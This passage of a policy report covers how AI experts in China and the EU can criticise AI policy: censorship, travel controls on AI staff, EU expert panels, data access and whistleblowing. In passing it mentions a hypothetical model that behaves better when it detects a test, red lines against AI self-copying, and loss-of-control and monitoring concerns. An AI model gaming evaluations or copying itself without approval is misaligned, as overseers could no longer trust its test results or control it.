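The two civil society groups judge the data protection law more harshly than Xavier does. They say it weakened India's freedom of information law by prohibiting the release of any "personal information", a ban officials could use as an excuse to withhold records. An engineer investigating why an algorithm had removed families from a welfare list might need those records.

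## China's limits on speech and travel for AI experts

Like India, China invites the public to comment on draft technology rules, but critics who comment can lose their audience. In July 2024 the Ministry of Public Security and China's internet regulator published a plan for a national internet identity and gave people a month to respond. Lao Dongyan, a professor of criminal law at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote on the microblog platform Weibo that the scheme was like fitting a monitor to everyone's online behaviour. Weibo removed the post. CNN later reported that the platform also barred her from posting for three months.

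### Lao Dongyan's objections to surveillance

Lao is a lawyer rather than an engineer, and she knows most about what officials can do with personal data once they hold it. Her early objections were to facial recognition. In 2019 a Beijing transport official proposed using it to sort subway passengers for different levels of security check. Lao objected that nobody had published the sorting criteria or shown a legal basis for it. The next year the managers of her housing compound told residents to register their faces to get in. She wrote to the managers that this was unlawful, and after a meeting with local officials, the managers let residents use a card or a phone instead.

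National rules later moved in the same direction. In 2021 the Supreme People's Court told judges to support residents who ask for an alternative to facial recognition to enter their building. Since June 2025, regulations have forbidden organisations from making facial recognition the only way to verify someone when another method would work. It is unclear how much Lao contributed to these changes, because she was one of several critics and a legal scholar in Hangzhou had successfully sued a wildlife park over its face scans.

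Lao fared worse when she criticized state surveillance. In January 2022 she wrote that the authorities had used the pandemic as a pretext for controlling people with technology, including facial recognition. The post disappeared within 20 minutes, according to CCAS, an Indian research centre that studies China. That May, censors deleted another of her posts, about the mass surveillance behind the zero-COVID policy. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese censors delete post hitting out at mass, high-tech pandemic surveillance* reported that she posted again two days later, asking the highest judicial authorities to pay attention to the privacy risks. In September, a month before a Communist Party congress, her Weibo account, which had more than 400,000 followers, was suddenly empty. Stella Chen of the *South China Morning Post* wrote that it was unclear how or why.

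The identity scheme that she criticized in 2024 works through an app run by the police. Users submit an identity document and a face scan, and the app issues a code and a digital certificate that let them open accounts on other platforms without giving a name or identity number. The government says this protects personal data because companies would hold less of it. But a central system could also give the police a single record of the services each person signs in to. China already requires people to register with online platforms under their real identity, so the police can find out who wrote a post by asking the platform. The new system could spare them from asking each platform separately.

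The final rules took effect in July 2025. Like the draft, they kept the scheme voluntary, and they required the government departments and industries that promote it to keep other ways of proving identity available. This partly addresses the fear that the scheme would become compulsory, but not Lao's main objection, because the police still run the central system.

Lao's suspension was temporary, and she kept writing on contentious subjects. By November 2025 she was posting on Weibo again, defending another legal scholar against an online backlash over the sealing of drug-use records. But the suspension began while the government was still collecting opinions on the scheme, so her followers couldn't hear from her when her criticism was most likely to matter.

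### Criticism that officials invite

Chinese experts have changed AI rules by criticizing drafts. In April 2023 the internet regulator proposed requiring companies that offer generative AI, such as chatbots, to ensure that their training data and their systems' answers were true and accurate. Lawyers and engineers pointed out that no company could guarantee this, because language models sometimes produce plausible but false text. The final version, published in July, called for companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy. It also exempted systems that companies develop but don't offer to the public.

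The same rules required AI systems to uphold "core socialist values" and forbade content that incites people to overthrow the political system, and both requirements survived the consultation. Experts had persuaded the regulator to lighten a technical burden on companies, which also suited the government's wish for a strong AI industry. Few had publicly asked the regulator to loosen political control over what chatbots may say.

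Scholars have also openly proposed whole AI laws without waiting for a government draft. In March 2024, a group that included Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law published one that would put stricter duties on developers of "critical" AI and lighter ones on open-source developers. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state institution, wrote a competing model law. Both were implicit criticisms of the existing rules, which dealt with one kind of AI at a time. The government had included an AI law in its legislative plans but then chose narrower measures, such as an AI clause added to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026.

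### Warnings about catastrophic risk

Several of China's most senior computer scientists have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe. In July 2023 Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the United Nations Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua professor and winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, joined Western researchers in writing a 2024 article in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks. He also helps lead the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping people make weapons of mass destruction.

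These warnings mostly agree with official policy. At the same Security Council meeting, China's ambassador said AI must not become a "runaway wild horse". A national framework published in September 2024 lists loss of human control over AI as a risk. Scientists who raise this risk are therefore not contradicting the government, and the fact that nobody punishes them is only weak evidence that they could oppose it.

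A call to stop developing the most advanced systems is a harder test of the Chinese government's tolerance, because it wants the country's companies to lead in AI. In October 2025 Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the technology company Baidu, signed a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public supports it. A month earlier the chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, had said the company was working towards superintelligence. Neither Yao nor Zhang is known to have suffered for signing. But the statement named no Chinese company or agency, and both men are eminent enough that punishing them would embarrass the government abroad.

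Company researchers sometimes speak frankly too. At a state-backed internet conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, Chen Deli, a senior researcher at the AI company DeepSeek, said he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He warned that AI could take over most human work within 10 to 20 years and said technology companies should help defend the public.

### Where the limit lies

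These cases suggest the hypothesis that the authorities tolerate warnings about AI as a technology but not criticism of surveillance, censorship or the Communist Party. The table also includes an economist, Gao Shanwen, to test this hypothesis outside AI.

| Criticism | Whose decision or claim it challenged | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Lao on face scans at her compound, 2020 | A property manager's | Residents could use other methods |
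| Experts on the draft rules for generative AI, 2023 | A regulator's, during a consultation | The regulator relaxed the accuracy rule |
| Yao and Zhang on superintelligence, 2025 | AI companies' | No known punishment |
| Lao on pandemic surveillance, 2022 | The state's | Censors deleted her posts |
| Lao on the internet identity, 2024 | The police's and internet regulator's, during a consultation | Weibo removed her post and suspended her |
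| Gao on economic growth, 2024 | Official statistics | A reported ban on public speaking |

Gao, then chief economist of a state-owned securities firm, told an audience in Washington in December 2024 that China's recent growth might have averaged about 2% a year, well below the official figure. He didn't mention surveillance, censorship or the Party. *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed people, reported that the remarks had angered President Xi Jinping and that the authorities had barred Gao from speaking in public.

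The hypothesis is therefore slightly wrong about which criticism is risky. The risk depended more on whether a critic challenged the state's own power or credibility. Lao criticized facial recognition safely when a property manager was responsible for it, while Gao got into trouble over a statistic. An AI researcher who warned that chatbots deceive people would probably be safe, but one who published evidence that official figures understated the jobs lost to AI might not be.

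Audience size could also explain part of the difference. Lao was writing for hundreds of thousands of followers, while a proposed AI law mainly interests specialists. A better test would compare how the authorities treat the same objection to the identity scheme in a law journal and on Weibo. If only the journal article stayed available, they would appear to be managing public opinion rather than expert debate.

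### What Chinese censors remove

The best-known research on this question, *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), found that censors cared less about criticism than about protest. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected millions of posts from almost 1,400 Chinese social media sites soon after publication. When they checked again later, about 13% of the posts had disappeared.

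Censors were not much more likely to remove criticism of leaders and policies than praise. They were far more likely to remove posts about events that could bring people together in person, such as protests, even when the posts supported the government. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, they removed rumours that salt could protect people from radiation, because the rumours had sent crowds to the shops. In a 2014 experiment, the same team wrote posts, submitted them to 100 sites and found a similar pattern. This design was stronger because the researchers controlled the wording instead of comparing posts that strangers had written for different reasons.

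The 2013 study found two exceptions, pornography and criticism of the censors. Lao's 2024 post is close to the second. She criticized a tool for controlling the internet, and the internet regulator that co-wrote the plan also supervises censorship.

In *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (2019), Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky reanalysed the original study's data and argued that much of the surviving criticism concerned policies on which the government had asked for opinions. Uninvited criticism was riskier than the original study suggested. Their finding fits the experts who commented on the generative AI rules, but not Lao, who also wrote during an official consultation. An invitation seems to protect comments on how to carry out a policy more than arguments that the state shouldn't have the power at all.

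These results apply only loosely to AI experts today. The 2013 study used posts from 2011, before Xi became leader and tightened controls on popular commentators. Most of the posts came from ordinary users, whose complaints censors could ignore more easily than a Tsinghua professor's. The method also counts only deleted posts, so it misses suspended accounts and posts that experts decided not to write. China scores in the lowest tenth of countries for academic freedom, which is a reason to expect many such unwritten posts.

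### From travel advice to surrendered passports

Gao made his remarks abroad, where Chinese censors could not delete them. Travel controls can prevent such speeches, though officials have imposed them on AI experts mainly to protect technology.

Around the start of March 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to a summary of the report in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), officials worried that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress. They also feared that the US might have an executive detained as a bargaining chip, as they believed had happened when Canada arrested a Huawei executive at the US's request in 2018. Those who still went had to report their plans beforehand and, on their return,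 tell the authorities what they had done and whom they had met.

The warnings were advice rather than a ban. According to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, they came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek is based. But an executive whose company needs local officials' goodwill may find such advice hard to ignore. Timsina passes on a report that the founder of another major AI company cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 on instructions from Beijing.

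DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for a model that rivalled leading American ones at a much lower reported cost. That March, according to NDTV, *The Information* reported that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key research staff to stop them going abroad without approval. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* noted that nobody had established whether the order came from the company or the state, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees it covered.

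The difference matters legally because China's passport law forbids any organisation to withhold a passport unlawfully. Song and Guan, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explain that an employer may have internal rules on holding travel documents, but only a competent authority can impose a restriction that border officers enforce. An employee without a passport can't leave the country either way. But if the company took the passport on its own initiative, the employee might get it back by resigning.

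### The Manus founders

The clearest case of individuals being stopped from leaving China involves a business deal. Manus, a company founded in Beijing, makes an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. It moved its office to Singapore in July 2025, and in December Meta announced it was buying the company for about $2 billion. The Chinese authorities said they would review the sale because Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology, according to Fortune (2026).

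In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of investment rules and then told them not to leave China. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this account to the *Financial Times*, which cited three unnamed people. The order kept both men from their homes in Singapore, but they could move freely within China, according to The Standard's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*. Meta said its deal with Manus complied with the law.

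When asked about the exit bans the next day, a foreign ministry spokesperson said he was unaware of the matter (Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026)). In April the government ordered Meta to undo the purchase. China routinely imposes exit bans on people it may investigate, so the Manus case is not evidence of a special policy for AI experts or of punishment for criticism. But it showed other founders that moving a company abroad might not stop Beijing from restricting its staff.

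### Approval for private-sector staff

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported a broader restriction, again citing unnamed people. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), government agencies had begun requiring some AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. China had long restricted travel by officials, senior staff of state companies and some academics, but Nusca (2026) noted in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* that the extension to private AI companies was new. The restriction covered founders, executives and researchers, but nobody explained whether seniority or the type of work decided who needed permission.

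On 31 July the government published a regulation on leaving and entering the country, which took effect on 15 September. The official announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), emphasized travel safety and said only that the regulation "refines restrictive measures". The full text, which Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives in Chinese and English, contains two provisions that matter to AI experts.

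The first provision lets the commerce ministry and other national authorities stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if the person has broken rules, such as those on exporting technology, in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security. The regulation sets no maximum length for these bans. The second provision covers citizens who commit unlawful acts abroad that harm national security or interests. After they return, a national department or a provincial government can bar them from leaving again for six months to three years.

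Experts disagree about how far the first provision reaches. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), an analysis by a Japanese trade-security body, concludes that the regulation clearly allows exit bans over threats to national security even without a breach of export rules. The lawyers Song and Guan argue that the provision applies only after a violation, and that the authorities cannot stop people from leaving merely because of their job or employer. The wording favours Song and Guan's reading, but an older law lets national departments impose exit bans on anyone who might endanger national security. An official who could not prove a violation might use that power instead.

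The technology rules may also be easier to break than they seem. China has restricted exports of some AI techniques since 2020, and Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether a conversation could count as transferring controlled technology. A commentator quoted by Asia Times took "may endanger" to mean that officials would act before any harm was done. Taiwan's government, whose citizens China treats as its own, objected that the regulation legalizes border practices that previously had no legal basis and gives enforcers more discretion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026).

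Thirteen days after the regulation took effect, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and semiconductor executives now also needed permission to travel, even for short trips. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, reported that the requirement was not a blanket ban and that the sources did not know whether it applied to the relatives of every restricted person.

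| Measure | Evidence | Official position |
|---|---|---|
| Advice against US trips, 2025 | Unnamed sources | No immediate comment |
| Passports held at DeepSeek, 2025 | Unnamed sources | Unconfirmed; the order may be the company's own |
| Exit bans on two Manus founders, March 2026 | Three unnamed sources | Foreign ministry "unaware" |
| Travel approval for private AI staff, May 2026 | Unnamed sources | Unconfirmed |
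| Exit bans over technology security, September 2026 | Published regulation | Confirmed |
| Approval for some relatives, September 2026 | Unnamed sources | Unconfirmed |

The regulation makes the press reports more believable but doesn't explain them, because it punishes violations, whereas the reported approvals depend on a person's work or family. Those approvals must rest on some other rule, perhaps unpublished, or on officials' informal power over companies. Several news organisations have reported the controls, but many of the later articles repeat Bloomberg's and so don't independently confirm it.

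### The case for the controls

Chinese AI companies, like any others, have training methods that a foreign competitor could copy, and American companies can offer very large salaries to the engineers who know those methods. The United States also restricts the sharing of its technology. Its export rules can treat telling a foreigner about controlled technology as an export, even if the conversation takes place in California.

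But export rules of that kind restrict what a person may share, while a travel approval controls whether the person can go at all. An engineer who planned to discuss only published work would still need permission. The controls may also harm the industry they are meant to protect. Nusca reports that Damien Ma, director of the research centre Carnegie China, told the newspaper *Lianhe Zaobao* that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

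### How travel controls could limit criticism

Travel approvals could discourage criticism, since people who need permission for each trip have a reason not to annoy the officials who grant it. If a colleague who praised the national AI strategy went to a conference in Paris and another who questioned it did not, a researcher may wrongly conclude that the criticism was the reason. The approval requirement also extends to families, which gives experts more to lose. A founder might accept missing a conference but not want a daughter to lose her place at a foreign university.

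The rules on reporting back could also discourage private conversations. A Chinese engineer who must tell the authorities whom they met may avoid an American government scientist, even to discuss a danger that worries both countries. If they do meet, the American also has a reason to say less.

People who receive an exit ban may not find out why. The regulation normally requires written notice of the facts, the reasons and the ways to appeal, but officials can withhold the notice if it could affect national security. That exception could easily apply to work that the government considers strategic. The provision on acts abroad covers only unlawful acts, and criticizing an AI policy at a conference is not in itself illegal. But China's laws on state secrets and subversion are broad, and the regulation does not require a court to decide that anyone has broken them.

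China has previously stopped an expert from travelling to speak. In November 2018 the economist Sheng Hong, head of Unirule, an independent economics institute in Beijing that often criticized government policy, tried to fly to a Harvard symposium on China's economic reforms. Border officers turned him back and told him his departure could endanger national security. No comparable case involving an AI researcher is public. Without such a case or testimony from the people affected, the argument that the new controls limit criticism of AI policy is based on incentives rather than observed behaviour.

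### The effect on joint safety work

Cooperation on AI safety depends partly on knowledge that people don't write down. Suppose an engineer at a private company in Hangzhou discovers that a model behaves better when it detects a test, and a workshop in Singapore invites her to explain. If officials refuse her permission to travel, she may still be able to publish the result, but researchers elsewhere could not ask her in person which other tests she had tried, why they failed and how sure she was. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), an analyst named Li at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, calls this unwritten knowledge the "tacit layer" and predicts it will stop moving between countries. Li expects elite researchers and founders to keep some ability to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers lose more of theirs.

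The evidence so far doesn't show a collapse in exchange between Chinese and foreign AI experts. Researchers from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences took part in a conference on AI safety research priorities in Singapore in April 2025, after the advice against US trips. In July the International Dialogues on AI Safety met in Shanghai, and the participants included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI based in Canada. Written exchange also continued. In September 2025 *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, to which the company had added details about safety in response to the reviewers.

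These examples are limited because they came before the approvals reported in May 2026 and because the scientists at the meetings were mostly academics. The newest restrictions affect the better-informed people who build models at private companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, according to Timsina, but he rarely appears in public and may not have wanted to go.

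Attendance lists could provide better evidence. If the number of Chinese company researchers at safety meetings abroad fell sharply after May 2026, but the number of Chinese academics did not, that would suggest the travel approvals were the cause. Meetings in the United States would be a poor test, because Chinese researchers may miss them for lack of a visa. Meetings in Singapore would be better, because Chinese citizens can visit without one.

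InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) relays Bloomberg's suggestion that the limits may also lead Chinese specialists with international ambitions to emigrate early in their careers, before they become important enough to need permission to leave. From abroad they could criticize Chinese AI policy more freely, though they might still be cautious because of relatives in China. They would also know much less about what Chinese companies were building.

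## The European Union's expert groups, data access and whistleblower channel

AI experts in the European Union rarely risk losing their passports by criticizing policy, but officials can leave their criticism out of important policy documents. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, belonged to the group that wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI. He wanted the guidelines to name things that nobody in Europe should ever do with AI. In slides for a talk at the European Parliament in March 2019, three weeks before the guidelines came out, Metzinger (2019) wrote that there were "no non-negotiable Red Lines any more".

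### The expert group of 2018 and 2019

The group had 52 members. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for defining the red lines. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, the two held several workshops and proposed ruling out research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. Members from industry then pushed to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document. The published guidelines instead refer to "concerns" and "tensions" that developers should weigh against other aims.

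Metzinger's slides listed 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Klöver and Fanta counted 26 industry members, half the group, because they included people from lobby associations. They counted only four experts in ethics.

Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, also thought the group was too close to industry. She pointed out that the software company SAP had in effect three representatives: an employee, a lobby association it belonged to, and the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. Pachl said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of that association, had made sure the term "red lines" disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she called the result a breakthrough and credited the group's diversity.

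Metzinger and Pachl were both on the losing side, so their account of how the term disappeared may be incomplete. But they had different employers and concerns, and the published text confirms the outcome. Half the seats would also have been enough to block wording in a group that needed broad agreement.

Academics, as well as companies, pressed for deletions. Metzinger and others had drafted a section on long-term risks, including AI systems intelligent enough to escape human control. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, recalls helping Metzinger with text that the group left out of the guidelines. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section on long-term risks stayed in. The group reduced the section to a footnote, writing that many members considered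 such risks unrealistic.

Metzinger was free to criticize the guidelines publicly, and did so in a newspaper article when they came out. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reprinted parts of it. He called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on their subject. He accused companies of "ethics washing", meaning discussing ethics to delay binding law. As a professor he could safely write this, but an official who read only the guidelines would not have learned how strongly some of the experts disagreed. The group could have shown this disagreement by printing a signed minority opinion, as many courts do.

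The EU later put some of the red lines into law through the AI Act of 2024.

| Proposed red line | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | Banned if the score leads to unjustified treatment or to harm in an unrelated part of life |
| Identifying people by their faces | Police may not do it live in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person |
| AI systems in disguise | Allowed, but people must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI |
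| Autonomous weapons | The Act exempts military uses |

Metzinger's work may have helped, but campaigners and members of the European Parliament also demanded bans. In 2020 he and another member of the group, Mark Coeckelbergh, were still complaining that the Commission had ignored its own experts in its plans for AI regulation (Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*).

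### The AI Act's scientific panel

The AI Act created a permanent panel of scientists to advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, along with a separate advisory forum where companies and campaigners can argue for their interests (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)).

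| | Expert group, 2018–19 | Scientific panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 52 | 60 |
| Company employees | 23 | None, by the Commission's description |
| Declarations of interest | Commission refused to release them | Published with members' biographies |
| Main task | Writing voluntary guidelines | Advising on enforcement and warning of risks |

The change in declarations matters because outsiders could not check the earlier group for conflicts of interest. When reporters asked for its members' declarations of independence, the Commission replied that the declarations contained personal data, according to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*. Even Access Now, a digital rights organisation that had argued for red lines as a member of the group, took some money from technology companies.

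Under the AI Act, panel members must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or models and may not take instructions from anyone. The Commission chose them for their expertise and appointed them as individuals, with no more than three from any country (European Commission). At least four-fifths must come from the EU or its close partners such as Norway and Switzerland, and every member state has at least one (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). Ten members come from elsewhere, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI.

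Independence from AI companies is hard to define in a field where the best evaluators work closely with them. The panel includes Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk, who has worked at METR. Both organisations are among OpenAI's embedded assessors. Excluding such people would deprive the panel of some of the leading experts in testing advanced models. But a member may share an employer's reasons for staying on good terms with OpenAI. Published declarations at least let readers see the connection, and a member could stay out of decisions about a company that gives their employer access.

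The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal, reasoned warning to the AI Office. The panel can issue one if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model is powerful enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules. The AI Office can then demand documents from the company, test the model and, if necessary, restrict it or order its withdrawal. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a company when the panel needs it for its work.

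An alert does not oblige the AI Office to act, however, and it goes to officials rather than the public. Members also sign a declaration of confidentiality, so they give up some of their freedom to criticize the enforcement they can now influence. If the AI Office received an alert about a model and did nothing, for example, a member who had seen the company's documents could not simply publish them.

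The Commission had announced no qualified alert by early November. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of AI models, how well humans can monitor models, and AI that improves itself. Seven years earlier, the Commission's experts had put similar worries in a footnote. The topic of monitoring was also close to the work of Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had just dismissed.

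### AlgorithmWatch and Instagram

Experts outside such panels need their own data, and companies can make it hard to collect. In March 2020 AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions, began studying how Instagram ranks pictures. About 1,500 volunteers installed a browser add-on that sent the organisation a copy of what appeared in their feeds. AlgorithmWatch concluded that Instagram probably encouraged people to post pictures showing their bodies in particular ways, and that politicians reached more people if their pictures contained no text. Facebook, which owned Instagram, denied both findings and said the research was flawed, but did not list the flaws.

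In May 2021 Facebook asked AlgorithmWatch for a meeting. According to AlgorithmWatch, Facebook said the group's project broke its ban on automated data collection, and that the company would have to move to "more formal engagement" unless AlgorithmWatch resolved the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue. It ended the project on 13 July and deleted its data, saying it could not risk a court case against a trillion-dollar company. It made the case public in August, after Facebook had disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University.

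Facebook denied threatening to sue. In a statement that Engadget's *Researchers shut down Instagram study following backlash from Facebook* printed in full, the company said it was concerned about users' privacy and had contacted AlgorithmWatch several times so that the project could comply with Facebook's terms and continue.

Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can avoid the word "sue" and still make a small organisation worry about the cost of "formal engagement". Facebook had a serious privacy argument, because volunteers' feeds contained pictures by people who had never agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch answered that its server deleted these people's data immediately, and that anyone could verify this in its published code. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), even receiving and deleting personal data counts as processing it, so the deletion reduced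 the legal risk but didn't remove it. A judge might have found the research justified, but AlgorithmWatch gave up before the case could reach one.

### Obtaining data under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 made some of this access a legal right. Article 40 applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can use it to study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections, fundamental rights or children.

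A researcher can request public data, such as posts that anyone can see, directly from the platform. Obtaining internal data takes longer:

1. The researcher first checks that public data would not be enough, then consults the platform's catalogue of internal data. The catalogue need not be complete, and the researcher can ask for data missing from it (European Commission).
2. The researcher applies through an EU website, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one in the country where the platform is based. A home regulator gives only an opinion, and the platform's regulator decides.
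3. The deciding regulator has about 80 working days to check the application.
4. If it approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the ground that it does not have the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, and the regulator has 15 days to rule on it.
5. The researcher receives the data under agreed security conditions. The regulator can end access later if the researcher no longer meets the requirements (Mondaq).

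Even without mediation or a lawsuit, a disputed request could therefore take about 20 weeks. Ireland's regulator makes most of the decisions because it was responsible for 15 of the 25 services covered in 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, lists seven requirements in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must be able to keep the data secure, and show that they need all of it for the period requested. The research must help explain or reduce systemic risks in the EU, and applicants must publish the results free of charge.

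Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi applied on 28 October 2025, the day the website opened. Their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator refused their application on 19 February 2026, about 15 months after the vote.

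Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, report that they failed five of the seven requirements. The Irish regulator did not accept their proof that they worked at a university because the documents were not in one of its official languages. It also found too little evidence of their data security and their independence from commercial interests, and asked for better reasons for the data and periods they had chosen.

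They partly blame themselves. They applied before the regulators published detailed guidance, and treated the form like a grant application when it was the start of a legal procedure. They advise involving a university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the beginning. They also defend strict checks, since the data could expose weaknesses in Europe's elections. But two of the team had taken part in a pilot scheme for Article 40. If a team with that experience could fail so many requirements, a doctoral student whose university has no lawyers available to help has little chance.

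The regulators had received 49 applications for internal data by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). A Commission official said then that no researcher had yet obtained access but that regulators were getting closer to granting it (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference that regulators had still not approved any applications, according to a summary of her talk (Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). Nearly a year after it opened, the system had apparently not produced any internal datasets, although regulators may have approved some applications since.

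Requests for public data have gone better, depending on the platform. Two researchers from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, which tracks applications, said in March 2026 that X had rejected about three-quarters of them and TikTok had approved about three-quarters (Bruns (2026), in *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms*). A study comparing the two platforms needs both to agree. If their decisions were independent, its chance would be

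0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19

or about one in five. The institute relies partly on what researchers choose to report, so the true rates could differ.

*Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports that platforms have refused some applications by arguing that the research was not solely about understanding systemic risks in the EU. The data they supply can also differ from what ordinary users see. Researchers can detect these differences by collecting some of the same material themselves, which is one reason they want to keep methods like AlgorithmWatch's.

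### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. Two of the three breaches concerned transparency for people investigating the platform. X's advertisement archive was unreliable, and its terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, for instance by scraping (copying pages automatically). The third breach was its misleading blue check marks (Pingen, in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). X also made access harder for researchers who applied through its official procedure. The Commission gave it 90 working days, until about mid-April 2026, to fix the problems with research access (European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). The Weizenbaum Institute's figures on rejections predate that deadline.

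Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee released the decision and called it a "secret censorship ruling", although EU law required the Commission to publish it (Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*). The fine preceded the US entry bans on five Europeans. The finding about research access did not order X to remove any posts, and it would help researchers whether they wanted to show that X deleted too much or too little.

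The decision would have strengthened AlgorithmWatch's position in 2021, because Facebook could not have relied so easily on a general ban on automated collection. It would not have settled the dispute, because although the right to public data extends to nonprofits, it is unclear whether a personal feed, which Instagram arranges differently for each user, counts as public. AlgorithmWatch could have requested the ranking data only if a regulator accepted it as a research organisation.

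Article 40 will soon apply to ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated as a very large search engine because the DSA has no category for AI services. OpenAI must meet the additional duties by the end of December 2026, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Researchers could then ask, for example, for OpenAI's internal measurements of how often ChatGPT gives wrong information about voting. The DSA covers services that the public uses, so it probably won't give researchers access to a model that OpenAI is still testing. The AI Act lets the AI Office examine such models but gives academics no similar right.

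### Reporting a breach from inside

Employees already have much of the information that academics must apply for. In November 2025 the AI Office opened an online tool for people who work for or with AI developers to report suspected breaches of the AI Act. They can report anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can reply through an encrypted inbox.

The tool can hide a person's identity, but legal protection against dismissal comes from the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which member states must implement through their own laws. The AI Act extended the directive to cover breaches of the Act, with effect from 2 August 2026. To be protected, anyone who used the tool in the eight months before that date and was identified had to show that the report also concerned a field the directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

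The directive protects employees, contractors, trainees, shareholders, job applicants and former staff. They need reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true and that the directive covers it, so they are still protected if they make an honest mistake. They may go straight to the authorities without telling their employer first. If the employer later dismisses them, it has to prove that it did so for a reason other than the report.

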